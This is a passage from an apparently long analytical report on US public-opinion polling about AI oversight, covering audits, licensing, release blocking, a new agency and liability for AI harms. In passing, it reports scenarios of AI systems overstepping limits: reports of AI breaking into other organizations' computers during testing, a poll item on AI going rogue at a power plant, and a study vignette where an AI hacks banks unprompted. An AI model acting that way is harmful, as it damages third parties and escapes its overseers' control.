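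Forty-nine percent of Verasight's respondents said the government should generally have the final say when a company and a regulator disagree about whether a particular model is safe, while 16% said the companies should and 35% were unsure. If the wording favored either side, it favored the companies, because only their option came with a reason (that they understand the technology better than regulators). Democrats and Republicans were almost equally likely to choose the government, at 53% and 52%.

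Far fewer people had a view on an actual dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. Asked whom they trusted more to judge the model's safety, 30% chose the government, 14% chose Anthropic, and 56% said they didn't know enough to say. People who want the government to have the final say in principle may have no opinion on whether it is right in a given case. Republicans favored the government by 38% to 9%, perhaps partly because their party controlled it.

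### Do people want audits because they distrust AI companies?

Verasight attributes support for regulation partly to doubts about whether companies can regulate themselves. In its survey, 43% said the rules AI companies have proposed for their own industry were designed mainly to benefit the companies, while 9% said they were designed mainly to protect the public. Another 15% said both motives counted equally, and 33% were unsure. Distrust of the companies may explain why people want outside auditors.

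The totals show that suspicion that the proposals mainly benefited the companies can't fully explain support for outside review. Of every 100 respondents, 57 did not express this suspicion, and only 11 opposed outside review. Even if all 11 opponents were among those 57, that leaves 46 supporters, so at least 80% of the group wanted outside review.

The age groups point the same way. The figures below come from Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

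| Age | Say industry's proposals mainly benefit companies | Very concerned about AI that humans can't control | Strongly support outside review | Support outside review (total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 53% | 34% | 45% | 84% |
| 30–49 | 43% | 43% | 51% | 86% |
| 50–64 | 39% | 52% | 54% | 91% |
| 65+ | 39% | 56% | 60% | 94% |

Fear of the technology is a more likely main reason for wanting audits than suspicion of companies. Support for audits rises with age, as does concern about losing control of AI, while young adults were the most suspicious of companies but the least supportive of audits. If the four age groups were about equal in size, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be at most about 8 points, well below the 14-point gap in suspicion and the 15-point gap in strong support.

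Still, this compares four age groups that differ in many other ways. Within each group, the people most suspicious of companies could also be the most supportive of audits. Verasight could check this by cross-tabulating the two answers.

How much people distrust AI companies also depends heavily on the question:

- In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by Anthropic, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI development and use, according to Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*.
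- In a 2026 poll by Bentley University and Gallup, 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, as Semafor reported.
- In Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025), 50% trusted the technology companies that develop AI to ensure proper guardrails.

Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that trust in technology companies had risen to 61% by early 2026. Trust in independent experts rose from 56% to 71% and trust in federal agencies from 42% to 51%. The newer survey ran from January 29 to February 4, only five months after the previous one, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026). Such large increases for three very different groups in so short a time may be partly due to a change in the sample or the questions.

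The newer survey gives another reason to doubt that people must distrust companies to support verification. In it, 86% rated trust and verification as important "even if it slows innovation", and 61% trusted technology companies. At least 47% must therefore have held both views, which is more than three quarters of those who trusted the companies. The two views are compatible, just as a passenger can trust Boeing and still want someone else to certify the plane.

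### Does support hold among people who distrust the government?

Verasight published its results by age and party but not by trust in government, so support for outside review among people who distrust the government can only be estimated indirectly. About 51% of respondents did not give the government the final say in a safety dispute. Even if everyone who opposed outside review was in that group, 78% of the group supported it. But most of the group were unsure who should have the final say, which is different from distrusting the government. Among the 16% who preferred to leave the decision to the companies, the same calculation puts support for outside review anywhere from about 30% to 100%, a range too wide to show whether most of them supported it.

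Fathom's 2025 figures show how trust in experts compares with trust in the government within each party.

| | Trust independent experts | Trust federal agencies | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 59% | 40% | 19 points |
| Independents | 48% | 33% | 15 points |
| Republicans | 56% | 50% | 6 points |

The preference for experts was strongest in the two groups that trusted federal agencies least. But independents, who had the least trust in agencies, also had the least trust in experts. Some people who distrust the government seem to distrust everyone else on the list, so an outside auditor may not reassure them. Fathom's label for the experts, which mentioned groups "representing the public interest", probably also raised the experts' rating.

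Democrats offer another indirect test, because their trust in federal information has dropped sharply since 2024 (AP-NORC, 2026). Yet 91% of Democrats supported outside review in Verasight's June 2026 survey, and 78% favored government audits in Maryland's 2025 survey, when Trump was already president. Distrust of the people in office evidently did not turn most Democrats against either kind of audit, although party is a rough proxy for views on government.

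People's reasons for distrusting the government also matter. In four focus groups that Fathom held with Ohio and California voters in August 2025, participants complained mainly that the government was too slow and lacked expertise. "Our legislators aren't AI experts," said one California Democrat. People with that complaint have good reason to welcome outside specialists. People who object to government power might not welcome them, because officials would still have to enforce a law requiring outside review and probably decide who qualifies as independent.

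Neither Verasight nor Gallup specified who would choose and pay the outside examiners. Under the companies' September 2026 commitment, each company hires its own auditor. Some of the 89% who supported independent review might not consider an auditor hired by the company independent.

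## Licensing, power to block a release and a new agency

Licensing and a power to block go further than testing because either can stop a release. The difference matters most when officials do nothing, perhaps because they are short of staff or haven't noticed a problem. The model then stays off the market under licensing but reaches the public under a power to block.

A new agency could have the power to issue licenses or block releases, or it could only give advice. CAISI, for example, tests models but cannot stop a company from releasing one. The Senate draft from September 2026 would let the government block unsafe models. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet models with input from industry.

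### Licenses

Most polls that mention AI licenses by name date from 2023. In April of that year, the polling company Ipsos asked 1,120 Americans about "requiring AI developers to obtain licenses or certifications", and 74% supported the idea while 12% opposed it. These figures come from *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of polls that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024.

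The wording was ambiguous because a certification can be voluntary and an "AI developer" can be a single programmer, so some respondents may have pictured a professional qualification. Voice of the People's *Current Polling on the Government's Role in Regulating AI* lists the result as evidence that majorities support "a licensing process for AI developers", without mentioning certifications.

Many respondents in the Ipsos poll seem not to have thought of licensing as a strong measure. Only 38% wanted the government to have a major role in overseeing AI, while 49% wanted a minor role and 13% wanted none. Since 74% supported licenses or certifications and 62% wanted a minor role or none, at least 36% must have held both views. Deciding which companies may release advanced AI would be a major role by most standards, so these respondents may have had in mind a license that nearly every applicant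 eventually gets, like a driver's license.

Three months later, the AI Policy Institute asked about licenses as part of a package. The package would require a license for any organization producing advanced models, and safety evaluations and independent expert audits for all advanced models. The institute reported in *Poll shows voters want rules on deep fakes, international standards* that voters supported the package by 64% to 13%. YouGov interviewed 1,001 voters online from July 18 to 21, 2023, with a margin of error of 3.3 points.

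Among the same voters, 65% supported and 11% opposed requiring companies to show that advanced models are safe before release. Adding a license and audits barely changed the level of support. Perhaps few people object to licenses, or perhaps few noticed them next to the safety evaluation. Respondents who liked two parts of the package and disliked the third had to accept or reject all of it.

Pollsters seem to have largely stopped using the word "license" since then. Support for pre-release testing doesn't show support for licensing, because someone can want tests without wanting the government to decide who may release a model. But a few later questions describe mandatory government approval, which is effectively licensing.

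From January 19 to 21, 2025, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people online to choose between "safety mandates" and no regulation. Under the mandates, companies could release their most advanced models only after a government oversight board had certified that they had properly accounted for extreme risks. Under the other option, AI systems would not be regulated and users would bear all responsibility for illegal uses. Seventy-three percent chose the mandates, 7% chose no regulation and 20% were unsure, with a margin of error of 3.5 points (AI Policy Institute toplines, 2025).

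*Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported 73% support for safety requirements combined with approval by a board. It was published by Transformer, a news publication about AI that commissioned the poll. Respondents could choose only the mandates, no regulation or "not sure", so the 73% may include people who wanted safety requirements without a board. When the alternative was a temporary ban on more powerful systems, 58% chose the mandates.

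In a June 2026 poll by the same institute, 78% of respondents chose "regulatory guardrails" and 8% chose no regulation. The guardrails were a similar set of mandatory safety measures, but without the board or certificate. Excluding unsure respondents, support was 91% both for this version and for the earlier one with the board. Compulsory approval therefore appears to have reduced support only slightly, if at all, at least when the alternative was one that hardly anyone wanted. However, the surveys were 17 months apart and differed in their samples and in some of the risks they named, so the comparison could miss a modest effect.

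Government approval might get less support if respondents were offered a more attractive alternative. The May 2026 poll of Republican voters for Americans for Responsible Innovation can't show whether it would, because its two main answers, government approval and drug-style review, overlapped.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation asked about testing decision-making programs, such as those that screen loan applications, in its *Survey on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Respondents read that the government, or a third party it had verified, would test the programs, and that any program that failed would not be approved for general use. After reading five arguments for the proposal and five against, 80.5% of 3,610 registered voters favored it.

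Some of that support was lukewarm. Before giving their final answer, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 labeled "just tolerable", and 70.5% rated it above 5. At least 10% of respondents therefore favored the proposal despite rating it just tolerable or worse. The gap was larger among independents, 71% of whom favored it, though only 57% had rated it above 5.

### A power to block

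In a June 2026 Verasight survey, 80% of adults supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk", including 45% who strongly supported it. About 20% were opposed, 6% of them strongly. Support was 9 points lower than for disclosure of test results or independent review in the same survey, and opposition was nearly twice as high. The same 1,690 people answered all three questions, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. A few people evidently accept mandatory disclosure or review but not a government power to block releases.

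The phrase "found to pose a risk" probably raised support. It presents the risk as established, when a real dispute would often be about whether the risk exists. It also sets no minimum level of risk. Nearly every useful AI system poses some risk, but respondents may have assumed a serious one.

Verasight's question about disputes between companies and regulators lacks the first of these advantages, and only 49% gave the government the final say. At least 31% of respondents (80 less 49) must therefore have supported a power to block without giving the government the final say, though such a power has little practical effect if the company can overrule the government.

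Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the answer options. On disputes, 35% were unsure, but Verasight did not offer that option on blocking. Among respondents who chose either the government or the companies on disputes, 75% chose the government, close to the 80% who supported blocking. If more than about one in six people had chosen "not sure" on blocking and support among the rest had stayed at 80%, overall support would have fallen below a supermajority.

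The question in the May 2026 poll of Republicans was more specific. It identified the danger and who would judge it, and 81% would let the government delay a release, which is milder than blocking one. There appear to be no national polls whose questions describe a realistic risk, specify who decides and mention that a company could lose its product.

### A new federal agency

The largest recent survey on an AI agency covered competitive states and congressional districts before the 2026 midterm elections. The Program for Public Consultation ran it with Voice of the People, a nonprofit that promotes the use of public opinion in policymaking. Between May 27 and June 25, the program interviewed 19,564 adults from opt-in panels, at least 600 in each of 11 states and at least 400 in each of 28 districts.

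The survey asked whether respondents favored creating a federal agency that would "monitor new AI programs and try to anticipate potential problems". The agency would also define best practices, make policy recommendations and enforce regulation. According to Voice of the People, support in the battlegrounds ranged from 75% to 83% overall, from 76% to 89% among Democrats and from 66% to 85% among Republicans. In the program's national survey in February, 80% favored the agency, including 85% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans.

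Support varies so little across battlegrounds that the differences may be due to chance. If support were 79% everywhere, results from samples of 400 to 600 people would still span about 8 points. Finding 83% support in one district and 75% in another is therefore not good evidence that the second is more hostile to regulation.

The parties agree so often partly because of how the Program for Public Consultation chose its questions. Its *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) explains that the battleground questionnaire included only proposals that had won support from both parties in the program's earlier surveys. This selection weakens the claim that the parties agree on most issues much more than it affects the estimate of support for this one agency.

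The description of the agency may have had a larger effect. Few people would object to three of its four tasks, which amount to watching, advising and setting good practice. The fourth, "enforce regulation", could mean anything from sending letters to shutting down a company, and the survey included no information about the agency's budget. The survey's question about a government-designed test for decision-making AI did not identify the new agency as the tester, so the two answers together do not show support for an agency that licenses frontier models.

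People who accept an agency may still prefer a different overseer. An agency like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ranked first on Just Capital's list of possible overseers, but with only 23%.

In January 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT, Monmouth University asked about a federal agency that would regulate AI much as the FDA regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices, and found 55% in favor. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked almost the same question that April and found 70% in favor. AI Impacts lists four other polls from that year about a body to regulate or oversee AI. The last column of the table excludes respondents who did not take a side.

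| Pollster, 2023 | Proposal | For | Against | For, among those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January | Federal agency, similar to the FDA | 55% | 41% | 57% |
| Public First, March | New agency, similar to the FDA | 50% | 23% | 68% |
| Data for Progress, March | Dedicated federal agency | 62% | 27% | 70% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Federal agency, similar to the FDA | 70% | 21% | 77% |
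| Ipsos, April | Oversight body for AI | 69% | 18% | 79% |
| AI Policy Institute, July | Regulation by a federal agency | 56% | 14% | 80% |

The last column rises with every poll. Americans may have warmed to the idea as they heard more about AI during those months, but six pollsters using different wordings could also produce this pattern by chance. Monmouth, which found by far the most opposition, was the only one to interview by telephone. Other polls in the table came from groups with a position on AI, including the AI Policy Institute. The Maryland program's 80% in 2026 matches the last figure in the column, so the table shows no sign of further growth since the middle of 2023.

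### Putting CAISI into law

Congress could give an existing office, CAISI, a permanent legal basis instead of founding a new agency. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute told likely voters that CAISI tests American and foreign models for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that a future administration could eliminate or weaken it. The institute said supporters of a law want consistent testing regardless of who is in office. Opponents warn of "unnecessary bureaucracy" and too much government influence over the industry.

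Voters supported the law by 64% to 17%, just short of a supermajority.

| | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Republicans | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| Independents | 57% | 13% | 29% |

Independents were the least likely to support the law and also the least likely to oppose it. 29% were unsure, the highest share of independents on any policy question in the survey. Among those who took a side, 81% supported the law, slightly more than among Democrats or Republicans. Their lower support therefore reflects uncertainty more than opposition, which is understandable when the question concerns the legal status of an office few people have heard of.

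The institute had asked a similar question in January 2025, when the office was called the US AI Safety Institute. At that time, 56% supported putting it into law, 12% were opposed and 32% were unsure. Between the two surveys, President Trump's administration kept the office under a new name, and Republican support rose from 48% to 66%. Republican opposition also rose, from 14% to 18%, and the unsure share fell from 38% to 16%. The rise in support seems to have come from undecided Republicans splitting in about the same way as the rest, since support among Republicans who took a side was 77% in the first survey and 79% in the second.

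In 2025, the institute's next question described a bill that would put the office into law and also set up testing facilities, prize competitions and shared data for research. Support for this bill was 47%, 9 points lower than for the legal status alone. Some respondents may have worried about the cost. The earlier question had also described the office's mission at length, including its aim of protecting public safety and individual rights, and the question on the bill did not.

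None of this measures support for a stronger CAISI. A law could preserve the office as it is, with voluntary testing and no power over releases.

### Does distrust of government reduce support for an agency?

If many Americans want AI rules but dislike federal bureaucracy, an agency should be less popular than the rules it would enforce. Polls that asked the same people about both test this most fairly. Each cell in the table below gives support first and opposition second.

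| Survey | Agency or office | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data for Progress, March 2023 | Dedicated agency: 62–27 | Disclosure of training data: 79–11 |
| Ipsos, April 2023 | Oversight body: 69–18 | Licenses or certifications: 74–12 |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Regulation by a federal agency: 56–14 | Licenses, safety evaluations and audits: 64–13 |
| AI Policy Institute, January 2025 | AI Safety Institute in law: 56–12 | Mandatory cybersecurity standards: 68–9 |
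| Program for Public Consultation, February 2026 | New agency: 80% support | Government test for decision-making AI: 78% support |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | CAISI in law: 64–17 | Safety tests by companies before release: 71–13 |

The agency or office got less support in five of the six surveys, by 5 to 17 points. The largest gap, in the Data for Progress poll, is also the least reliable, because respondents read a favorable description of disclosure but a neutral one of the agency. In the three AI Policy Institute surveys, much of the gap came from people who were unsure about the agency or office. Without them, the gaps shrink to between 3 and 6 points.

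The result also depends on which rule the agency is compared with. In June 2026, 64% supported putting CAISI into law, while 59% supported government testing for national security risks, which is CAISI's own work. In the Maryland program's national survey, the new agency had 6 points more support than government audits of decision-making AI (74%), a gap larger than chance would normally produce. So if proposing an agency lowers support, the effect is small and doesn't appear in every comparison.

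In 2024, the Program for Public Consultation asked voters to rate five arguments against compulsory approval. The most convincing was that it would give "Federal bureaucrats excessive power in shaping AI programs" and let them build their own political bias into the tests, which 66% found at least somewhat convincing. Respondents read this argument last, just before giving their verdict on the proposal. At least 70% of those who found it convincing must still have favored the proposal, because only about 20% of all respondents did not favor it.

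The argument may still have reduced support for the proposal. Independents were the most likely to find it convincing (74%) and the least likely to favor approval (71%), while Democrats were the least likely to find it convincing (62%) and the most likely to favor approval (88%). Republicans fell between them on both questions. Three groups are too few to show that one attitude caused the other, especially since the groups differ in many other ways.

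Polls also show that many people want the federal government to regulate AI but don't trust it to do so. In an April 2023 Fox News poll of 1,004 registered voters, 76% said it was at least somewhat important for the federal government to regulate AI, while 59% had little or no confidence in its ability to do so properly. At least 35% must have given both answers, which is more than half of those who lacked confidence. Ipsos likewise reported in *Few Americans trust the companies developing AI systems to do so responsibly* (2023) that most Americans did not trust the federal government to regulate AI. A few months earlier, 69% of Ipsos respondents had supported an oversight body.

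Party differences in 2026 also suggest that distrust of government does not strongly reduce support for an agency. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had become more likely than Republicans to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports similar doubt among most Democrats and independents, with Republicans divided. Yet in the Maryland program's national survey, which was under way when Pew conducted its interviews from February 17 to 23, Democrats were 6 points more favorable to an agency than Republicans. Many Democrats may doubt the current administration but expect an agency to outlast it.

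Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, found no link between people's trust in their government and their agreement that AI requires regulation, after controlling for age, education, ideology and several other characteristics. They surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States, as part of an experiment in December 2025.

Respondents also chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random, so Lundgren and Tallberg could measure each feature's effect separately. Putting safety ahead of innovation made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal. Giving authority to government instead of letting companies regulate themselves added about a quarter as much, although Americans were among those who preferred government authority. People seem to care more about a rule's purpose than about who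 runs it, which would help explain why distrust of government reduces support for regulation so little.

Distrust becomes more visible when pollsters ask who should control the technology itself. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 through a panel run by the research organization RAND. When asked how important it is to monitor and oversee the most capable systems, 78% answered 6 or higher on a scale of 10. But when asked whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" such systems, respondents most often chose "none of the above". Among those who named an arrangement, more than half chose a partnership, either between countries or between government and business, and fewer chose the US government alone. Operating the most powerful AI is a much larger job than regulating the companies that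 operate it, so people who don't want the government to run these systems could still want it to regulate those companies.

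## Legal liability for harm caused by AI

Testing rules and licenses are meant to prevent harm. Liability applies after harm occurs, when someone sues, and it needs no new agency because ordinary courts can decide the case. It can also prevent harm, since companies that expect to pay for accidents have a reason to avoid them. Americans can already sue a business whose negligence injures them, but courts have not yet settled how much care AI companies owe the public.

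### What a liability question can specify

A liability rule must specify who pays for harm. The developer builds the model, the deployer offers it to customers, and the user gives it instructions. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, but a bank may deploy a chatbot that runs on another company's model.

Lawmakers must also choose between negligence and strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it was careful. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that no US jurisdiction has enacted strict liability for AI products. The European Union will apply it to AI products released on or after December 9, 2026.

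When several parties are at fault, the liability rule determines how much the victim can collect from each. Under proportionate liability, each party pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything from any one of them. Suppose a victim loses $100,000 and a jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a rich company and 98% on someone with no money. The company owes $1,000 under the first rule and $99,000 under the second. The choice of rule could matter a great deal for AI, because a scammer who misuses a model will often have far less money than its developer.

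Companies liable for harm caused by AI may have to pay damages to the victim or fines to the government, and executives may personally face criminal penalties. A safe harbor protects companies from some or all liability if they take specified steps, such as following a safety standard.

One bill can contain several of these choices, and someone could support one provision and oppose another. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a 2026 Senate proposal that would let people sue developers for negligence and under strict liability. It would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified a product or intentionally misused it, and would make developers and deployers jointly liable if both contributed to the harm.

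### Harmful advice from chatbots

In a poll by the magazine The Argument, 79% of voters said companies should "definitely" or "probably" be legally liable if people follow a chatbot's advice and the outcome is harmful. Most also wanted chatbots to meet the same legal standards as licensed professionals when giving financial (73%) or medical (75%) advice. The Argument's *We need to be able to sue AI companies* reports that the answers barely differed by race, sex, income, education or 2024 vote, though older voters were more likely to choose "definitely". The article does not give the poll's dates or sample size.

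Taken literally, the 79% supported strict liability, since the question didn't require the advice to be careless or even wrong. But at least 52% of voters (79 plus 73, less 100) must have supported both liability for harmful advice and the professional standard for financial advice, and licensed advisers don't normally owe clients money just because a sensible investment fell in value. Many of these voters were probably thinking of bad advice rather than all advice that turned out badly.

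Demand Progress asked a narrower question in September 2025. Respondents chose between two statements:

- People harmed by "misleading, illegal, or otherwise faulty recommendations" from AI should be able to hold developers, deployers or both liable for damages.
- Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon".

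Adults chose the first statement by 59% to 20%, and registered voters chose it by 62% to 20%. The alternative was worded about as unattractively as possible. A supporter of limited liability would more likely talk about small companies or frivolous lawsuits than about chemical weapons. Even so, support was 20 points lower than in The Argument's poll, partly because 21% of adults were unsure. Among adults who chose a statement, 75% chose the right to damages.

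As early as September 2023, 73% of voters said AI companies should be liable for harm from technology they create, and 11% said they should not. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters for the AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, and the margin of error was 3.2 percentage points.

### Harm to children and large-scale harm

The Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed preemption of state AI laws, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for a report published in January 2026. About 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports strong support for the surveyed AI regulations among both Trump and Harris voters. The survey concentrated on six states, five of them Republican, and added a national sample, so the national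 figures may be based on far fewer than 6,200 interviews.

The survey also described five harms and asked whether the company should face "major financial fines or penalties".

| What the AI did | Support for major fines or penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
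| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Toscano and Stone call this support for liability, but fines punish a company without necessarily compensating anyone. Some respondents may want the teenager's family to be able to sue but oppose a major fine. That could help explain why support for penalties in the suicide case was about 10 points lower than support for holding companies liable for harm to children generally.

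People clearly distinguished between serious and minor harms. Still, 43% supported a major penalty for bad homework help, which is a lot for such a minor harm. Some of that support probably reflects dislike of AI companies more than a considered view of what the mistake deserves.

The institute also tested whether liability could affect votes. It randomly assigned each respondent a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, then asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters favored candidates who supported liability for harm to children. Toscano and Stone warn that people's predictions of their own votes should be treated with some skepticism. Random assignment makes the comparison between positions fair, but it can't show how much AI would matter in an election mainly about prices or immigration.

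In an earlier survey of 2,000 people, conducted in September 2025, the institute found that respondents favored, by about 9 to 1, giving families a right to sue when AI products harm a child. This question covered damages claims, which the question on fines did not, but only for harm to children.

### Safe harbors and liability shields

In February 2026, the Future of Life Institute asked likely voters to choose between two statements on liability, reported in *AI Principles*. Under the first, people and companies that build AI are responsible for the harm it causes. The second would limit accountability to "real negligence and fraud" and provide safe harbors for "good-faith builders", on the grounds that sweeping liability would make teams afraid to release products and push innovation elsewhere. Respondents chose the first by 72% to 15%, with 13% unsure.

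Each statement bundled liability with other policies. The first also called for clear safety standards, oversight and honest reporting of failures, while the second called for light oversight. Neither statement would fit someone who liked safe harbors but wanted strong safety standards.

The 72% also does not establish support for strict liability. In the same survey, 73% agreed and 11% disagreed that developers and deployers should be liable for defects, misrepresentation of what their products can do, and inadequate safety controls. This statement ties liability to something the company did wrong. At least 45% of respondents must have agreed with it and also chosen the broad statement, and they may see no conflict between the two statements.

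In addition, 71% agreed that AI must not act as a "liability shield" for those deploying it, while 13% disagreed. That statement concerns companies that blame their software for their own actions, so it does not directly measure opposition to a law that limits developers' liability.

Under SB 3444, an Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, frontier developers would not be liable for "critical harms" that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they met a further requirement (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status for SB 3444*, 2026). Those harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage (PPC Land, 2026).

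OpenAI supported the bill, saying its approach reduces the risk of serious harm while still letting people use the technology. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase developers' liability, told Fortune (2026) that the requirement seemed "very weak" and that companies would get "near total protection" in return.

The bill would protect developers more than the option that only 15% chose in the Future of Life Institute's survey. That option kept liability for negligence, whereas a merely negligent developer could escape liability under the bill. The alternative in Demand Progress' question, which 20% chose, is closer to the bill. However, neither pollster described companies taking on a safety duty in exchange for protection, which is how a supporter would present the bill.

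### Fines and criminal penalties

Criminal penalties were at least as popular as civil liability in the Future of Life Institute's survey. Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed with criminal penalties for executives responsible for "prohibited child-targeted AI systems" or systems that cause catastrophic harm, while 12% disagreed. Sixty-one percent strongly agreed, compared with 52% who strongly agreed with the statement on developers' and deployers' liability.

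This doesn't mean people would generally rather jail executives than let victims sue. The item covered only the worst cases, and in one of them the executive had broken a law. It also combined two very different offenses, so some respondents may have agreed out of concern for children and others out of concern about catastrophes. It didn't specify whether an executive had to know about the danger, which is usually one of the first questions in a criminal case.

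In a Massachusetts poll reported by GBH (2026), voters generally supported nine regulatory steps, including penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Under a rule like that, a company could have to pay for failing to update a safety plan even if its model never harmed anyone.

### Which choices the polls left open

The table lists what the main questions specified. Where it gives two percentages, the second is the share that disagreed or chose the alternative.

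| Poll and subject | Who is responsible | Does the company have to be at fault? | Consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, 2023: harm from AI | AI companies | Not stated | Liability | 73%–11% |
| The Argument: chatbot advice | Companies | Not stated | Liability | 79% |
| Demand Progress: faulty advice | Developers, deployers or both | The advice must be faulty | Damages | 59%–20% |
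| Toscano and Stone: five harms | AI companies | Not stated | Major fines or penalties | 43% to 70% |
| *AI Principles*: broad or narrow liability | People and companies that build AI | Not stated; the alternative requires negligence or fraud | Responsibility for harm | 72%–15% |
| *AI Principles*: defects and poor safety | Developers and deployers | Defects, misrepresentation or inadequate controls | Liability | 73%–11% |
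| *AI Principles*: worst cases | Executives | Responsible for a prohibited system or a catastrophe | Criminal penalties | 77%–12% |

YouGov asked more than 18,000 consumers in 17 markets who was most to blame when a company's chatbot gives inaccurate information. Unlike the earlier questions, this one made people choose between the developer and the deployer. Most (54%) blamed the company using the chatbot, 26% its developer and 3% customers. If Americans think similarly, some who support making "AI companies" liable may mean the business using the chatbot rather than its developer.

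The choice of example matters, though. A company whose chatbot gives customers wrong information about its products has made a familiar kind of mistake, and it could have checked the chatbot's answers. But it may have no way to discover that the underlying model can help someone build a weapon.

When the same company builds and deploys an AI system, it gets most of the blame for harm. After reports that AI systems had broken into other organizations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked the British public in 2026 who was most responsible. Fifty-six percent chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers. The case involved no malicious user whom respondents could have blamed instead.

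Social media platforms could also be held liable when people use them to spread AI-generated content. *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (Verasight, March 2026) found that only 12% of 1,000 adults ranked the platform as the most responsible of four parties for harmful political content. Respondents who ranked another party first may still support holding platforms liable, since the law can hold several parties liable at once.

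### When a user misuses a careful company's model

Suppose a developer meets every safety standard, and a criminal still uses its model for an attack. A developer that took reasonable care would normally owe nothing under a negligence rule, but might have to pay under strict liability. Such cases are a good test of how far public support for liability extends, especially because Americans worry more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll.

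In February 2024, the AI Policy Institute's *Poll* (2024) asked 1,103 voters about liability when someone uses an AI model to help create a virus. Sixty-seven percent said the company that made the model should be liable. The institute describes another 13% in two ways, once as saying that the company should not be liable and once as saying that only the individual should be. The margin of error was 4.6 points.

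The same survey found even more support for liability over political deepfakes. Eighty-four percent said companies should be liable if their models are used to generate fake political content, and 4% disagreed. Support for Congress passing a law to make them liable was lower, with 70% in favor and 13% opposed.

The Institute for Family Studies found a similar result two years later. Support for penalties was 70% when AI gave instructions to a terrorist and 69% when it shut down a power plant on its own, so involving a human wrongdoer made no visible difference. But respondents in both surveys were not told whether the company had taken precautions, and they may have assumed a properly designed model would have refused to help.

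Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which a user tells an AI system to hack bank accounts. The developer had found in testing that the system could attack banks, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants blamed the user significantly more than the developer, but they rated the two about equally as causes of the harm. They also thought the developer was better able than the user to foresee the harm.

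Participants rated each party separately from 0 to 100, so they could blame the user heavily and still blame the developer. In a second version, the user asked only for money, the AI chose to hack the banks, and the developer had done no safety testing. Ratings of the developer's blame and causal role did not differ significantly from those in the first version. Carro and Lagnado did not include a developer that had tested its system properly and found no problem, so the high ratings show only how people judge a careless company.

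Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for AI-related harm. In one case, a scammer used AI to clone a woman's voice from her TikTok videos and fake a kidnapping, and her husband failed to check whether the call was real. The researchers wrote the case so that the company deploying the AI did not contribute to the harm. In one of the two groups that judged it, 44 of 52 people assigned the company no fault.

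This result suggests that many people who support liability in polls would excuse a company once they learned it had done nothing wrong. The evidence is limited because the participants were online volunteers and the loss was much smaller than a terrorist attack would cause. Nguyen and colleagues also classify all their cases as unintentional harms, so this one is an imperfect test of deliberate misuse.

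The mock jurors were not consistently tough on companies, even when they blamed the AI. About 36% initially assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't be legally at fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the victim, the user and the company. One participant changed their answers about a leaked manuscript as follows.

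| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | Not allowed |

The company's fault fell to 30%, and the victim would recover less money. If the company had absorbed the AI's share, its fault would have risen to 55%. In 71 of the 97 judgments that blamed the AI, at least part of its share went to the victim or user. Many participants had scaled up everyone's share, but the victim or user still received extra blame in 26 of the 95 judgments where the researchers could adjust for this.

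Voters who tell a pollster that AI companies should be liable might therefore, as jurors, assign those companies a fairly small share of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability partly for this reason, so that victims could collect from the company if the user has no money. Their proposal covers only companies and users that failed to take reasonable care, so a careful developer would still not have to pay.

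### The argument that liability deters useful products

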